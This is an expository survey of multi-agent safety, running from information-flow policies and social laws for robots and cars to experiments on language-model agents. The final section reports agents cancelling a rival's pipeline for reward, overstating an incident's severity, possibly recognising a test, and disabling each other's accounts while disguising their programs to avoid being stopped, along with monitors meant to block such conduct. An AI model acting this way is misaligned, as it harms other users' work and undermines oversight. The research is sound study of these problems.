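Some rules depend on what the same person did earlier. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash (1989) study rules for analysts who see the confidential plans of companies they advise. An analyst with inside knowledge of one oil company should not advise a competitor, so Brewer and Nash put competing companies in the same class and allow each analyst to see the files of at most one company in each class.

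A new analyst may start by reading any company's files. If she reads Oil Company A's, she may no longer read those of its competitor, Oil Company B, but she may still read Bank A's. If she had started with Oil Company B, she would have lost access to Oil Company A's files instead.

A fixed matrix can't allow this choice. The firm could assign companies to analysts in advance, but then the analysts couldn't choose. If it gave every analyst access to every company, nothing would stop them from reading the files of two competitors. Brewer and Nash also consider a case where an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over one of her clients. Whether the colleague may do so depends on which files he has already read, which a list of his current rights doesn't show. Brewer and Nash therefore add a second matrix that records who has accessed what.

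Tracking what each analyst has read does not prevent leaks. Suppose one analyst can read Oil Company A's and Bank A's files, and another can read Oil Company B's and Bank A's. If the first copies a fact about Oil Company A into one of the bank's files, the second can read it there, although both have obeyed the rule about reading. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that an analyst may write to a company's files only if she cannot read confidential information about any other company. They prove that confidential information then stays in the files of the company it came from.

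This severely restricts writing, because an analyst with one bank and one oil company as clients may not write to the files of either. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that analysts can write to only one object, and only at an early stage. In his version, the system prevents leaks by adding new conflicts of interest as it runs, which adds walls while allowing more writing.

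The policy can also cause joint harm itself. Brewer and Nash imagine a firm with five car companies as clients and five analysts, the fewest who could cover them all. Each analyst has read a different car company's files. If all five also choose Oil Company A, nobody can work for Oil Company B. Each choice was permitted, and no single choice would have left Oil Company B without an analyst. To avoid this, the firm has to hire more analysts or coordinate their choices, and coordination reduces the freedom the policy was designed to preserve.

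### Noninterference, stated exactly

The rule about writing deals with information that travels through files, but information can also travel in other ways, such as through a delay or an error message. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference covers any route that the model of the system includes, because it concerns what users see.

Their basic model is a machine that starts in a fixed state. Each command changes the state in a way that depends only on the current state, the command and the user who gave it, and the state determines what each user sees. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let *see*(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*. For a group of users *G*, let *w* − *G* be the same sequence with all of *G*'s commands deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *H* if and only if

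*see*(*w*, *u*) = *see*(*w* − *G*, *u*) for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*.

Suppose Hana and Leo share a printer, and Leo's screen shows a job counter. Hana's printing is supposed to be secret. The table compares two printers, one that keeps a single count of everybody's jobs and one that keeps a separate count for each user.

| Commands given | Leo sees, with one shared counter | Leo sees, with separate counters |
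|---|---|---|
| Leo prints | 1 | 1 |
| Hana prints, then Leo prints | 2 | 1 |
| Hana prints twice, then Leo prints | 3 | 1 |

Deleting Hana's commands from the second or third row leaves the first row. With the shared counter, the deletion changes what Leo sees, so Hana interferes with him. With separate counters, Leo's screen depends only on his own commands, so the definition holds for every sequence. An access matrix would be the same for both printers, because Leo has no right to read Hana's documents in either case.

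Goguen and Meseguer extend the model to systems in which some commands change users' permissions. A policy can then require noninterference to hold no matter how the permissions change. They leave out a problem that matters when users combine information: someone may be able to infer an unauthorised fact from facts he is authorised to know. If Leo is allowed to see the total pay of a team of four and the individual pay of three of its members, he can work out what the fourth earns.

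### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Goguen and Meseguer's definition assumes that the same commands always produce the same result. For systems that make random choices, computer scientists use generalised noninterference. It requires that for any possible run and any alternative secret inputs, there is another possible run with those secret inputs and the same public inputs and outputs, though the secret outputs may differ. An observer who sees only the public inputs and outputs therefore can't rule out any secret inputs.

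*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) is the classic source for the discovery that two systems can each have a security property of this kind and lose it when they are connected. An invented example with two mail relays, A and B, shows how. A client sends relay A either one confidential message or none. Each relay also sends the other either one confidential message or none, at random. At the end of the day, each relay publishes whether the total number of confidential messages it sent and received was odd or even.

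Each relay satisfies generalised noninterference on its own. If A's notice is "even", the client may or may not have sent a message, because A's own random message could have made up the difference. The same is true of B's notice and the messages B receives. But the table shows what an outsider learns from both notices once the relays are connected.

| A sends B | B sends A | Notices of A and B if the client sends nothing | Notices of A and B if the client sends a message |
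|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | even, even | odd, even |
| 0 | 1 | odd, odd | even, odd |
| 1 | 0 | odd, odd | even, odd |
| 1 | 1 | even, even | odd, even |

The notices match if the client sent nothing and differ if it sent a message. Both relays count the messages they exchange, so those messages cancel out when the outsider compares the notices.

The leak depends on feedback, meaning that messages travel in both directions between the relays. If B sent its random message to a third party instead of to A, the outsider could no longer tell whether the client was active, because any pair of notices could occur with either a silent client or an active one, given suitable random messages. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback always preserves noninterference. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there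 is feedback.

### Properties that survive connection

The relays fail because each can hide a secret input only by changing a secret output. To hide the client's message, A has to send B a different number of messages. This changes B's total, so to keep its own notice the same, B has to change what it sends A. A's total then changes again, so the client's message is no longer hidden.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) identifies properties that avoid this problem. One is separability, which requires the secret part of a run, including the secret outputs, to be independent of the public part. For any two runs a component can produce, it must also be able to produce a run that combines the secret part of the first with the public part of the second. The relays do not have this property, because if a relay sent and received no confidential messages, its notice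 can't be "odd".

Connecting separable components produces a separable system, even with feedback, provided that secret outputs go only to secret inputs and public outputs only to public ones. Given any two runs of the connected system, each component can combine its secret half of the first run with its public half of the second, because it is separable. The secret messages that one component sends still match those that the other receives, since they matched in the first run, and the public messages match because they did in the second. The components can therefore produce the combined run together, so the connected system is separable too. No component has to adjust its outputs to hide something, so no such adjustment can disrupt another component.

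McLean shows that a property called noninference also survives feedback. A system has this property if deleting all the secret inputs and outputs from any possible run leaves a possible run. When both components have it, so does the pair, because the deletion leaves the secret channels between them empty at both ends. But noninference can be too strict, because it rules out some harmless systems that produce secret output without secret input. It can also be too weak, because adding secret inputs may still change what the public sees. McCullough's own replacement, restrictiveness, also survives connection, and McLean recommends separability as a simpler alternative.

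These guarantees rule out useful behaviour. Under separability, the relays' notices can't depend on confidential messages, so nobody could use them to check for missing messages. Yet a relay with no connection to another could have published its notice without exposing the client. Like the product condition, a guarantee that each component can provide separately excludes some harmless behaviour.

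Generalised noninterference gives a single relay only weak protection, because it concerns what is possible, not how likely it is. Suppose relay A receives nothing from B and sends its random message 99 per cent of the time. If its notice reads "even", the client may or may not have sent a message, so the relay satisfies the definition. But an outsider who initially thought both equally likely should now be 99 per cent sure that the client sent one.

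### Why one run may not be enough

Many safety requirements are properties of single runs. For example, an auditor can tell from a complete record of one run whether the two servers were ever offline together. A system meets such a requirement if every run it can produce is acceptable, so removing possible runs cannot make a safe system unsafe.

McLean uses this fact to prove that generalised noninterference and its relatives are not properties of single runs. A device with two buttons and a light illustrates the argument. Someone secretly presses button 0 or button 1, and the light shows a random 0 or 1 regardless. An observer who sees the light learns nothing about the button from any of the four possible runs. If the two runs in which the light differs from the button are removed, the light always reveals which button was pressed. The original device could also have produced either of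 the remaining runs, so neither is unacceptable in itself. The new device leaks the secret because the other two runs are missing.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Formally, a property of single runs is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. An auditor can prove that a system breaks Goguen and Meseguer's original definition by producing two runs. With the shared printer, Leo gives the same command in both runs, but his screen shows 1 in the first and 2 in the second. It can be harder to prove that a system breaks the generalised version, because seeing the light match the button a hundred times gives good reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the light could never differ.

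Shrinking a permission set can never break the product condition, but removing possible runs from a secure system can make it leak. An engineer can cause such a leak without giving any agent a new permission, by replacing a random choice with a fixed one, perhaps to make the system easier to test.

Hyperproperties can concern delays as well as secrets. McLean gives the example of a system that must never let one group of users slow down another. A log may show that a program waited seven seconds for a database while another program was sending every query twice. It does not show how long the first program would have waited without the duplicate queries, so an auditor has to compare the run with others or know how the database works. An auditor can see an outage in a single run, but may not be able to tell from that run whether one agent caused another's delay.

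A monitor that sees only one run of the device with the light has a similar problem. If the button was 1 and the light showed 1, the monitor must either let the run pass or raise an alarm that would be false for the harmless device. Pandey and colleagues apply this reasoning to language-model agents and prove that a monitor that checks one action at a time cannot enforce some policies without raising false alarms.

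## Rules for individual agents that carry a proof of joint safety

A monitor has less to detect if the rules themselves prevent harm. The product condition states what such rules must satisfy when agents act only once. Robots and cars act repeatedly and react to one another, but researchers have also found rules for them under which no combination of permitted actions leads to a collision.

### Traffic laws for robots on a grid

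In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford hoped to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building and have members of the computer science department program them separately. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, looked for rules that would keep such robots from interfering with one another. They thought it unrealistic for one programmer to control every robot. But if the robots had to settle conflicts as they arose, they might have to negotiate at every step.

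Their model is a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, every robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and robots collide if they end up in the same cell. Each robot receives destinations at random times and tries to reach them quickly.

Their first law is for robots that can't sense one another. Every robot must keep moving along the same route, which snakes through every cell of the grid and returns to its starting point. All the robots advance one cell per step, so the distances between them along the route never change and they never collide. Every robot eventually reaches every destination, but on a 100 × 100 grid it needs 9,999 moves to reach the cell just behind it. The law also leaves programmers no choice of action at any step.

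The second law requires robots that can see the cells around them. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternate streets running in opposite directions. The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. The two maintenance programs needed a similar tie-breaking rule for when both check at the same instant. A robot is allowed only a few turns before it enters the block containing its destination. Inside that block, it has to follow a prescribed pattern of movement and may have to wait.

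Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that under the second law no collisions occur and a robot can reach a destination *t* steps away in about *t* + 2*n* steps. A trip of 100 steps on a 100 × 100 grid would take about 300, plus an extra delay that becomes negligible only on much larger grids. Much of the lost time is waiting that the law requires, during which a robot can switch off its engine, so a long trip uses little more energy than it would on an empty grid. Robots can still choose their own routes and the order of their errands.

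This guarantee holds only when the number of robots is small compared with the grid's width. For larger numbers, another of their laws lets every robot reach any one destination within 4*n* steps, without sensing or stopping. This law is more restrictive, and a robot with several destinations may need several laps.

### The difficulty of finding a useful law

A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also keep robots from reaching their destinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore call a law useful only if each agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. Shi and Naumov later used a weaker definition, which requires only that obeying the law rules out every prohibited outcome.

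Each new restriction makes agents more predictable to one another but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its own goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. But the designer has to solve the problem only once, before the agents start work.

The problem becomes tractable if each agent has few possible moves in any state and three other conditions hold: there are only a few important states, an agent has a short plan for getting between any two of them, and that plan always passes through the same sequence of states. Dropping any of these three conditions without adding others makes the problem NP-complete again. The problem is also tractable when an agent's state divides into a few simple components, such as a robot's location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component.

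Allowing richer laws does not necessarily put the search for one in a harder complexity class. Galimullin and Kuijer, in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, let a law permit an action only when certain agents have the power to bring about a given outcome, and prove that finding a law is still NP-complete. When several useful laws exist, a designer also has to choose among them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, study minimality and simplicity as criteria for that choice.

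### Checking a proposed law by computer

People can propose a law and have a computer check it. *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) gives a method for this using ordinary planning software. The method assumes that each agent chooses a plan that would achieve its goal if it were alone. A law is rationally robust if all the agents still achieve their goals when they act together, whichever such plans they choose and in whatever order their actions occur.

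The method keeps a separate copy of the world for each agent, in which only that agent acts, and one shared copy in which they all act. The planning software then searches for a counterexample, which is a set of plans that all succeed in the separate copies but lead to a failure in the shared one. If no counterexample exists, the law is robust.

Karpas and colleagues demonstrate the method on a crossroads where cars arrive from the north, south, east and west, all going straight on. With no law, the software found that cars could crash. They then made each car wait until the space in front of it was free, and the software found a deadlock, because four cars could each occupy one corner of the junction while waiting for the next corner to clear. Next they tried the familiar rule that every car gives way to the car on its right, but when four cars arrive together, each has another on its right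 and none can move.

Their final law requires only cars from the north and south to give way, and forbids all cars from entering a blocked junction. The software found no failure, which proved the law robust within their model. Each check took a fraction of a second.

Karpas and colleagues also define a stricter standard, adversarial robustness, under which each agent must still be able to achieve its goal when all the others try to stop it by lawful means. This standard therefore covers agents that use their permissions maliciously. The crossroads law would presumably fail it, because a car could lawfully drive into the junction and stay there. They prove that the same software can test this standard by treating all the other agents as a single opponent.

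The method finished 63 of 66 larger test problems, each within five minutes. These problems came from a planning competition and had no robust law built in, so the times may mostly reflect how quickly the software finds a failure, and proving that none exists can take longer. The proof applies only to agents that choose a plan in advance and then follow it, pausing where the law requires them to wait. It does not cover an agent that changes its plan after seeing what another has done.

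### Letting the computer find the law

*Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) uses this check to search for laws automatically. The program starts with no bans and looks for a counterexample. As in Shi and Naumov's lemma, any robust law must ban at least one action in that counterexample. The program tries banning each of those actions in turn, then repeats the check. If a set of bans leaves some agent unable to reach its goal, the program also rejects every larger set that contains it.

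Counterexamples make the search much smaller. In a problem with 800 possible actions, the program would otherwise consider 800 bans at the first step, but a counterexample with 30 actions reduces this to 30. Given enough time, the program will find a robust law if one exists.

The search often runs out of time. Nir and colleagues tried eight versions of it on 91 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per search. Together, the versions settled 22 problems, four of them by proving that no robust law existed. The program searches only for laws made of outright bans, so a law that requires agents to wait might still work for those four problems.

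The laws it finds can also be needlessly strict. In one air-travel problem, a search that started with small sets of bans found a law with four bans, while a search that kept adding bans until it succeeded found one with at least 48. Both laws are proven safe, but an agent under the second has far fewer options if its goal later changes.

### Laws for uncertain environments

A plan that is safe when every robot's move succeeds may not be safe when some moves fail, for example because a robot slips. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues extended social laws to actions with uncertain results in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (September 2026). They measure success by reward, giving later rewards less weight.

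Agent *i* could expect to earn *E*ᵢ by acting optimally if the other agents followed some default behaviour, usually doing nothing. The system is α-robust if each agent can still expect at least the fraction α of its own *E*ᵢ when all the agents act on the plans they made under that assumption. If α = 0.8, an agent with *E*ᵢ = 50 can therefore expect at least 40.

Their example is a two-by-two grid. A blue agent starts in the northwest corner and a red agent in the southeast, and each earns 1 if it reaches the other's starting corner. If they collide, both are stuck and earn nothing. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself more than 0, because the other might run into it. If the law allows only clockwise moves, blue travels through the northeast corner and red through the southwest, so they never meet and each earns 1.

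The 0 covers anything the other agent might do, while the 1 is based on the assumption that both agents follow their best plans. But the law makes the same difference if both agents follow their best plans in both cases, because without the law each has two equally short routes, and they collide if both choose the same corner.

The clockwise rule is also even-handed, but it leaves both agents able to act, unlike the even-handed law for matching pennies. Agents following the rule pass through different corners because they start in different places.

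Following the rules does not by itself guarantee the reward of 1. If red were allowed to stay in the southeast corner, blue would run into it there. In their larger experiments, Fernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by having agents enter the grid when they start and leave it when they arrive.

To find the highest α for a system, their algorithm lists every action that could belong to an agent's best individual plan. For each agent, it then finds the combination of listed actions that gives that agent the lowest reward, and divides that reward by the agent's *E*ᵢ. The lowest of these ratios is the system's α. This calculation requires a correct model of the environment and of every agent's rewards.

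A high α doesn't make a law good. A speed limit of 10 miles an hour would make cars' journeys very predictable, but would also lower the reward each could get on an empty road. Fernandez and colleagues therefore compare laws by α × *E*ᵢ. In one experiment, two agents swapped corners under a clockwise rule on grids of different lengths, and could slip if they moved fast. Also requiring them to move slowly helped on short grids, but on longer ones the lost time outweighed the benefit.

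A high α also doesn't rule out serious accidents, because it concerns average reward. If a safe trip earns 1 and a crash earns 0, a system with one crash in every hundred trips has an α of 0.99. A designer who wants to exclude crashes has to limit their probability separately or give them a much larger penalty.

### Safe distances between cars

Traffic is a harder case, because cars from different manufacturers share the road with human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. The simplest rule sets the minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

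*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*ᶠ² / 2*B*

If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols have the following meanings and example values, with both cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*ᵣ | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *v*ᶠ | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 1 s |
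| *a* | the most the rear car may accelerate while responding | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | the least the rear car will brake after responding | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | the most the front car can brake | 8 m/s² |

During its response time, the rear car travels up to 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs up to 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car travels at least 20² / 16 = 25 metres before it stops. The minimum distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

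The proof that no crash occurs assumes the rear car starts at a safe distance. While the distance stays safe, the car may drive in any way within its acceleration limit. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the car must respond within the response time and brake at the required rate. Even if the front car brakes as hard as it can at that moment, the safe distance leaves just enough room for this response. Either the cars stop without colliding, or the distance becomes safe again and the same argument applies. No car that follows the rule hits the one in front, so a line of such cars has no rear-end collisions.

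*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks this reasoning with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper proves that RSS prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other. It also translates the formal model into code while preserving the proof, so engineers can test the same rules in simulation.

The rear car needs to know only the current distance and speeds, because the formula already allows for the front car braking as hard as it can. Shi's large factory likewise didn't need to know what others would do, because it kept to 40 grams of pollutant.

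RSS keeps a car that follows it from hitting the one in front, but not from being hit from behind. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that no car can ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour alone. The guarantee for a single car is that it will never cause an accident. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reports the stronger claim that no accidents would happen at all if every car followed the rules.

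Other RSS rules concern visibility, cutting in and emergencies. Mobileye says that a car must swerve into another lane to avoid a crash, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings, as long as it doesn't cause a different collision. On its own, this rule could let two cars swerve into the same empty lane at the same time. RSS therefore also sets a minimum sideways distance, which accounts for both cars moving towards each other.

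### Choosing the numbers

The proof holds for any values of the response time and braking limits, so it doesn't determine which values engineers should use. The table shows how much the choice matters when both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. Each row differs from the example in one value.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Values in the example | 56.5 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
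| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |

If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² but its software still uses 4, the car may follow 20 metres too closely. It could then hit the car in front, even though the software applied the formula correctly. Errors in measuring speed or distance can have the same effect.

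More cautious values reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If each car is 4.5 metres long and stays 56.5 metres behind the next, a lane carries about 1,180 cars an hour at 20 m/s. With a gap of 36.3 metres, it carries about 1,760. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, warns that overly defensive driving would block traffic. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites research that calibrates the values against recordings of human driving and research that allows for uncertain perception. But recordings of ordinary driving contain few emergencies, so they are a weak guide to how hard another car might brake in one.

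RSS has influenced discussions of standards, but this does not mean that regulators require it. A presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, describes RSS as a possible benchmark for regulators. The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, sets out the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should cover. It does not require manufacturers to use RSS or set specific values for its limits.

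### When some agents disobey

The collision-free guarantees for robots and for traffic as a whole assume that every agent complies. Under the first grid law, a single robot that stops can cause a collision, because the robot behind cannot see it. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged the problem and asked how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents.

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge introduced *k*-robustness to measure this. Fernandez and colleagues describe it as the ability of a system of rules to keep working when a certain number of agents fail to comply.

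The same idea gives L0 an advantage over L1 as a law for the three factories. Under L1, which bans each factory from dumping on one day, a single violation can kill the fish. If factory *a* dumps on its forbidden day 1, the other two may lawfully dump then too. L0 gives each factory its own day. Its extra bans are unnecessary if every factory obeys, but they protect the fish from any single violation, because at most two factories can then dump on the same day. Two violations could still kill the fish.

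A count of violators is a crude measure when some agents matter more than others. A robot stalled at a busy junction may block many others, while one stalled in a remote corner may block none. Counting also assumes that violations are independent, although agents running the same faulty software may all break a rule at once.

### Making obedience worthwhile

Agents may also break a law because they gain by it. Under the second grid law, for example, a robot could arrive sooner by skipping a compulsory wait. Tennenholtz (1998) studied "stable social laws", which make it irrational for an agent to deviate. Driving on the right is a simple case, since nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else keeps right. He points out that a convention like this selects one joint action, whereas a social law can allow several.

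A designer can pay agents to follow a law that would otherwise leave them worse off. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, May 2026) proposes an auction in which the designer buys restrictions from the agents. Each agent reports how much it would lose by giving up each action. The designer then chooses a law and pays the agents, aiming to maximize the expected value of the resulting system minus the payments.

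The agents have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Suppose each ban costs factory *a* 5, factory *b* 8 and factory *c* 20, and the government compensates each factory for whatever cost it reports. If every factory must keep at least one day, the cheapest law that protects the river bans *a* twice and *b* once, for a total of 18. If *a* instead claims that each ban costs it 7, the same law is still the cheapest, but *a* receives 14 for bans that cost it only 10.

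Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism that calculates the payments differently, so that no agent expects to gain by misreporting its costs or to lose by taking part. The designer needs to know how likely the different possible costs are, but not each agent's true cost. Choosing the best law is computationally hard, so they translate the problem into a form that standard optimisation software can handle.

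They also assume that every ban burdens a given agent by the same amount, which has the same drawback as giving each of the factories' bans a fixed weight. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and plan to study more general measures of burden.

An agent that reports honestly might still break the law. The model rules this out by deleting the banned actions when a law takes effect, so an agent that has accepted payment can no longer take them. A real factory could take the money and dump on the forbidden day anyway, unless somebody could detect the violation and either withhold the payment or impose a penalty larger than the gain.

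## Experiments and measurements on language-model agents

The proofs about social laws and safe distances cover agents that follow a known rule or plan. A language-model agent decides what to do as it runs, so even the people who deploy it can't predict its choices from its permissions, and researchers have to run it and measure what happens. In some experiments, agents can interfere with each other's work. In others, each agent keeps to its own task, but the group still drives up prices or exhausts a shared resource.

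### Two releases and one pool of machines

Kanchi built two simulated workplaces. One is the incident queue, where agents interfered with each other's incidents, and the other is a system for preparing software releases. In the release system, two agents running on the same model each own one pipeline, a sequence of jobs, and must get it to pass by round 12. A shared pool of machines takes jobs in the order they joined the queue. An agent that plays perfectly can finish in round 9 or 10 without touching the other's work.

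The account behind each agent can also cancel or restart any pipeline in the project. If one agent does this to the other's pipeline, the other's score falls from 100 to 0. The agents have no other way to hold each other back.

How much it gains by doing so depends on the reward. If *S*ᵢ is agent *i*'s score and *S*ⱼ is the other agent's, agent *i* receives

*R*ᵢ = (1 − λ)*S*ᵢ + λ(50 + (*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ) / 2)

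With λ = 0, the reward is the agent's own score. With λ = 1, the reward depends only on the difference between the two agents' scores. An agent that fails while the other succeeds then receives 50 + (0 − 100) / 2 = 0. If it also ruins the other's release, both score 0 and it receives 50.

A detector without a language model compares the log of actions with the written assignments to determine whether an agent exceeded its scope. It does not infer intentions, and replaying the log always produces the same result.

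Kanchi's main experiment varied three things: whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the agent's list of candidate actions included acting on the other agent's pipeline, and whether the consequence of that action was stated. The tools for cancelling and restarting pipelines stayed available in all eight conditions, so the agents' permissions never changed. Kanchi ran each condition 52 times with each of three models. The table gives the number of episodes out of 52 in which an agent acted on the other's pipeline. Where the last setting is "either", both conditions had the same result.

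| Reward | Action on the list | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | no | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | yes | yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | no | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | yes | no | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | yes | yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent took the action when the list left it out. Competition alone made a clear difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stating the consequence as well led all three models to take the action more often, and Claude then acted on the other agent's pipeline every time.

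The zeros are not conclusive. Zero cases in 52 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. GLM-5 also returned no text in roughly three out of ten calls in two of the conditions that left the action off the list, so some of its zeros may come from missing responses rather than from avoiding the action. In an earlier, smaller trial with the incident queue, GLM-5 acted on the other agent's incident in 1 of 10 episodes when the list did not include that action.

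Even so, with the same permission sets, the frequency of the behaviour ranged from never to always. An inventory of permissions is therefore the right guide to what agents can do, but a poor guide to how often they will harm each other. If a designer takes an action off the menu without revoking the permission for it, the action stays in the product of permission sets, and an agent that thinks of it unprompted can still carry it out.

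The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were after the reward. In 88 per cent of the cases in the release pipeline where an agent acted on the other's work, it mentioned the reward formula or relative standing in its reasoning. But the agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes, so the experiment can't show that agents passed up an honest option that they could have completed.

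### Restraint and enforcement

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, left the other agent's work alone in all 100 of their episodes, although interfering would have benefited them. When they explained why, they usually cited harm or unfairness to the other agent, and much less often that the work belonged to someone else. Each condition had only 10 or 20 episodes, and Kanchi warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested.

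This kind of restraint depends on the agent recognizing the harm. An agent that cancels a colleague's job can tell who will be harmed. But neither of the two maintenance programs would see anything wrong with taking its own server offline, so the same restraint might not make the noon outage any less likely.

Enforcement removed nearly all the harm in the incident queue, where both agents could meet their deadlines with two rounds to spare. Across the three models, the other agent missed its deadline in 29 of 120 episodes without a safeguard, but in one of 240 with either the monitor or the vetting model. In that episode, an agent had overstated the severity of its own incident.

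The monitor was certain to stop every action outside an agent's scope, because it blocks exactly the actions the detector counts. The completion rates are more informative. Both agents finished in every episode with the monitor, but in only 16 of 40 Claude episodes and 21 of 40 DeepSeek episodes without a safeguard.

Agents in this environment often caused harm without exceeding their technical permissions, but rarely while staying within their delegated scope. The spare rounds probably helped, since an agent that lost the escalation slot for a while could usually still finish. Kanchi counted five overstatements under the safeguards, only one of which made the other agent miss its deadline. Overstatements might cause more missed deadlines in a busier queue.

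In both cases the damage came from one agent acting against another, so neither figure is a rate of joint harm in the strict sense. Both figures come from a single author's simulations, with at most 52 episodes per cell. Kanchi reports that some runs crashed and that the software deleted their partial logs before retrying, which may have slightly lowered the counts for agents without a safeguard.

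### Assignments that cannot all succeed

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three agents that, unlike Kanchi's two, could not all have done their jobs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assigned them to move the same program to three different programming languages, one per agent. At first, the agents had no information about one another.

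The three assignments conflicted, so only one of the agents could succeed. Each soon concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They stopped each other's processes, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own programs to avoid being stopped. Each agent could shut the others out using the same access it needed to do its job.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, but most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution. Some of the truces came after one agent had locked the others out. A monitor that enforced assignments could not have settled this dispute because all three assignments covered the same program, so whoever assigned the work would have had to notice the conflict.

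### Which groups can bring about an outcome

When several participants share control, a list of what each may do may not show what they can do together. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this across 13 settings of three coding tools: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. In each tool, a language model edits files and runs commands for a programmer.

Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they looked for groups that could bring it about but would fail if any one member were removed. A group may include the user, the main assistant, a second model that reviews requests, or helper agents that the assistant starts.

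| Codex setting | Assistant can do it alone | Assistant needs a reviewer | Nobody can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves requests | 318 | 279 | 2 |
| Model approves requests | 318 | 279 | 2 |
| Full access | 599 | 0 | 0 |

Under both approval settings, the assistant can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes (53 per cent) alone and another 279 with a second party. Under full access, it can bring about all 599 alone. Full access therefore makes only two more outcomes achievable, but it removes the need for a second party in 279 others. The average number of participants needed for an achievable outcome falls from (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.47 to 1.

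This shows a company whether its software enforces separation of duty. Adding agents does not necessarily separate authority. A helper agent that Codex starts can have the same authority as the main assistant, in which case either agent can bring about alone any outcome that the main assistant could. Chen and colleagues call this replicated authority. Authority is separated only when the second agent must take part, as when Gemini CLI sends requests to a reviewing model. In Gemini CLI's default setting, the reviewer raises the average number of participants from 1.86 to 2.84 without changing what the system can do.

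A new agent can be necessary for some outcomes and able to bring about others by itself. When a reviewing model approves requests in Codex, the assistant needs the reviewing model for 279 outcomes, but the reviewing model can bring about 134 of the other outcomes by itself.

Requiring two clerks for a payment is a safeguard because the second reviews the first one's work. The smallest group that can take the website offline also has two members, the two maintenance programs, but neither reviews anything. A measure that counts only participants would give the payment and the outage the same score. Adding more copies of these programs also makes the outage more likely, because each extra program with permission to take a server offline might do so in the same hour as another.

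Chen and colleagues measure which outcomes are possible, but not how likely or harmful they are, and they give all 599 outcomes equal weight. They also count every reviewer as a full participant, even a careless one, though they note that people accept most of the permission requests they see.

### Harmless pieces and a prohibited whole

Information can become dangerous when agents combine it. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent holds the number 12 and another holds 34. A third agent joins them into the access code 1234 and proposes to send it to somebody. A filter that looks for the complete code finds nothing wrong with either of the first two agents' messages.

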